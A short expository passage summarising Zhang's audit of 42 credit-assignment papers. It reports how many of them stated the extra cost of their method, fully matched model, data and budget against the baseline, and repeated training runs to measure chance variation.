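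Papers on credit assignment often leave out the numbers needed to judge whether a method is worth its extra cost. Zhang audited 42 papers, including some that use process reward models or other graders. Twenty-one gave a figure for the extra cost of their method, two gave a proxy, twelve described the cost only in words, and six did not report it. For the remaining paper, the question did not apply. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between their method and the baseline, and only ten repeated their training runs to measure variation due to chance.
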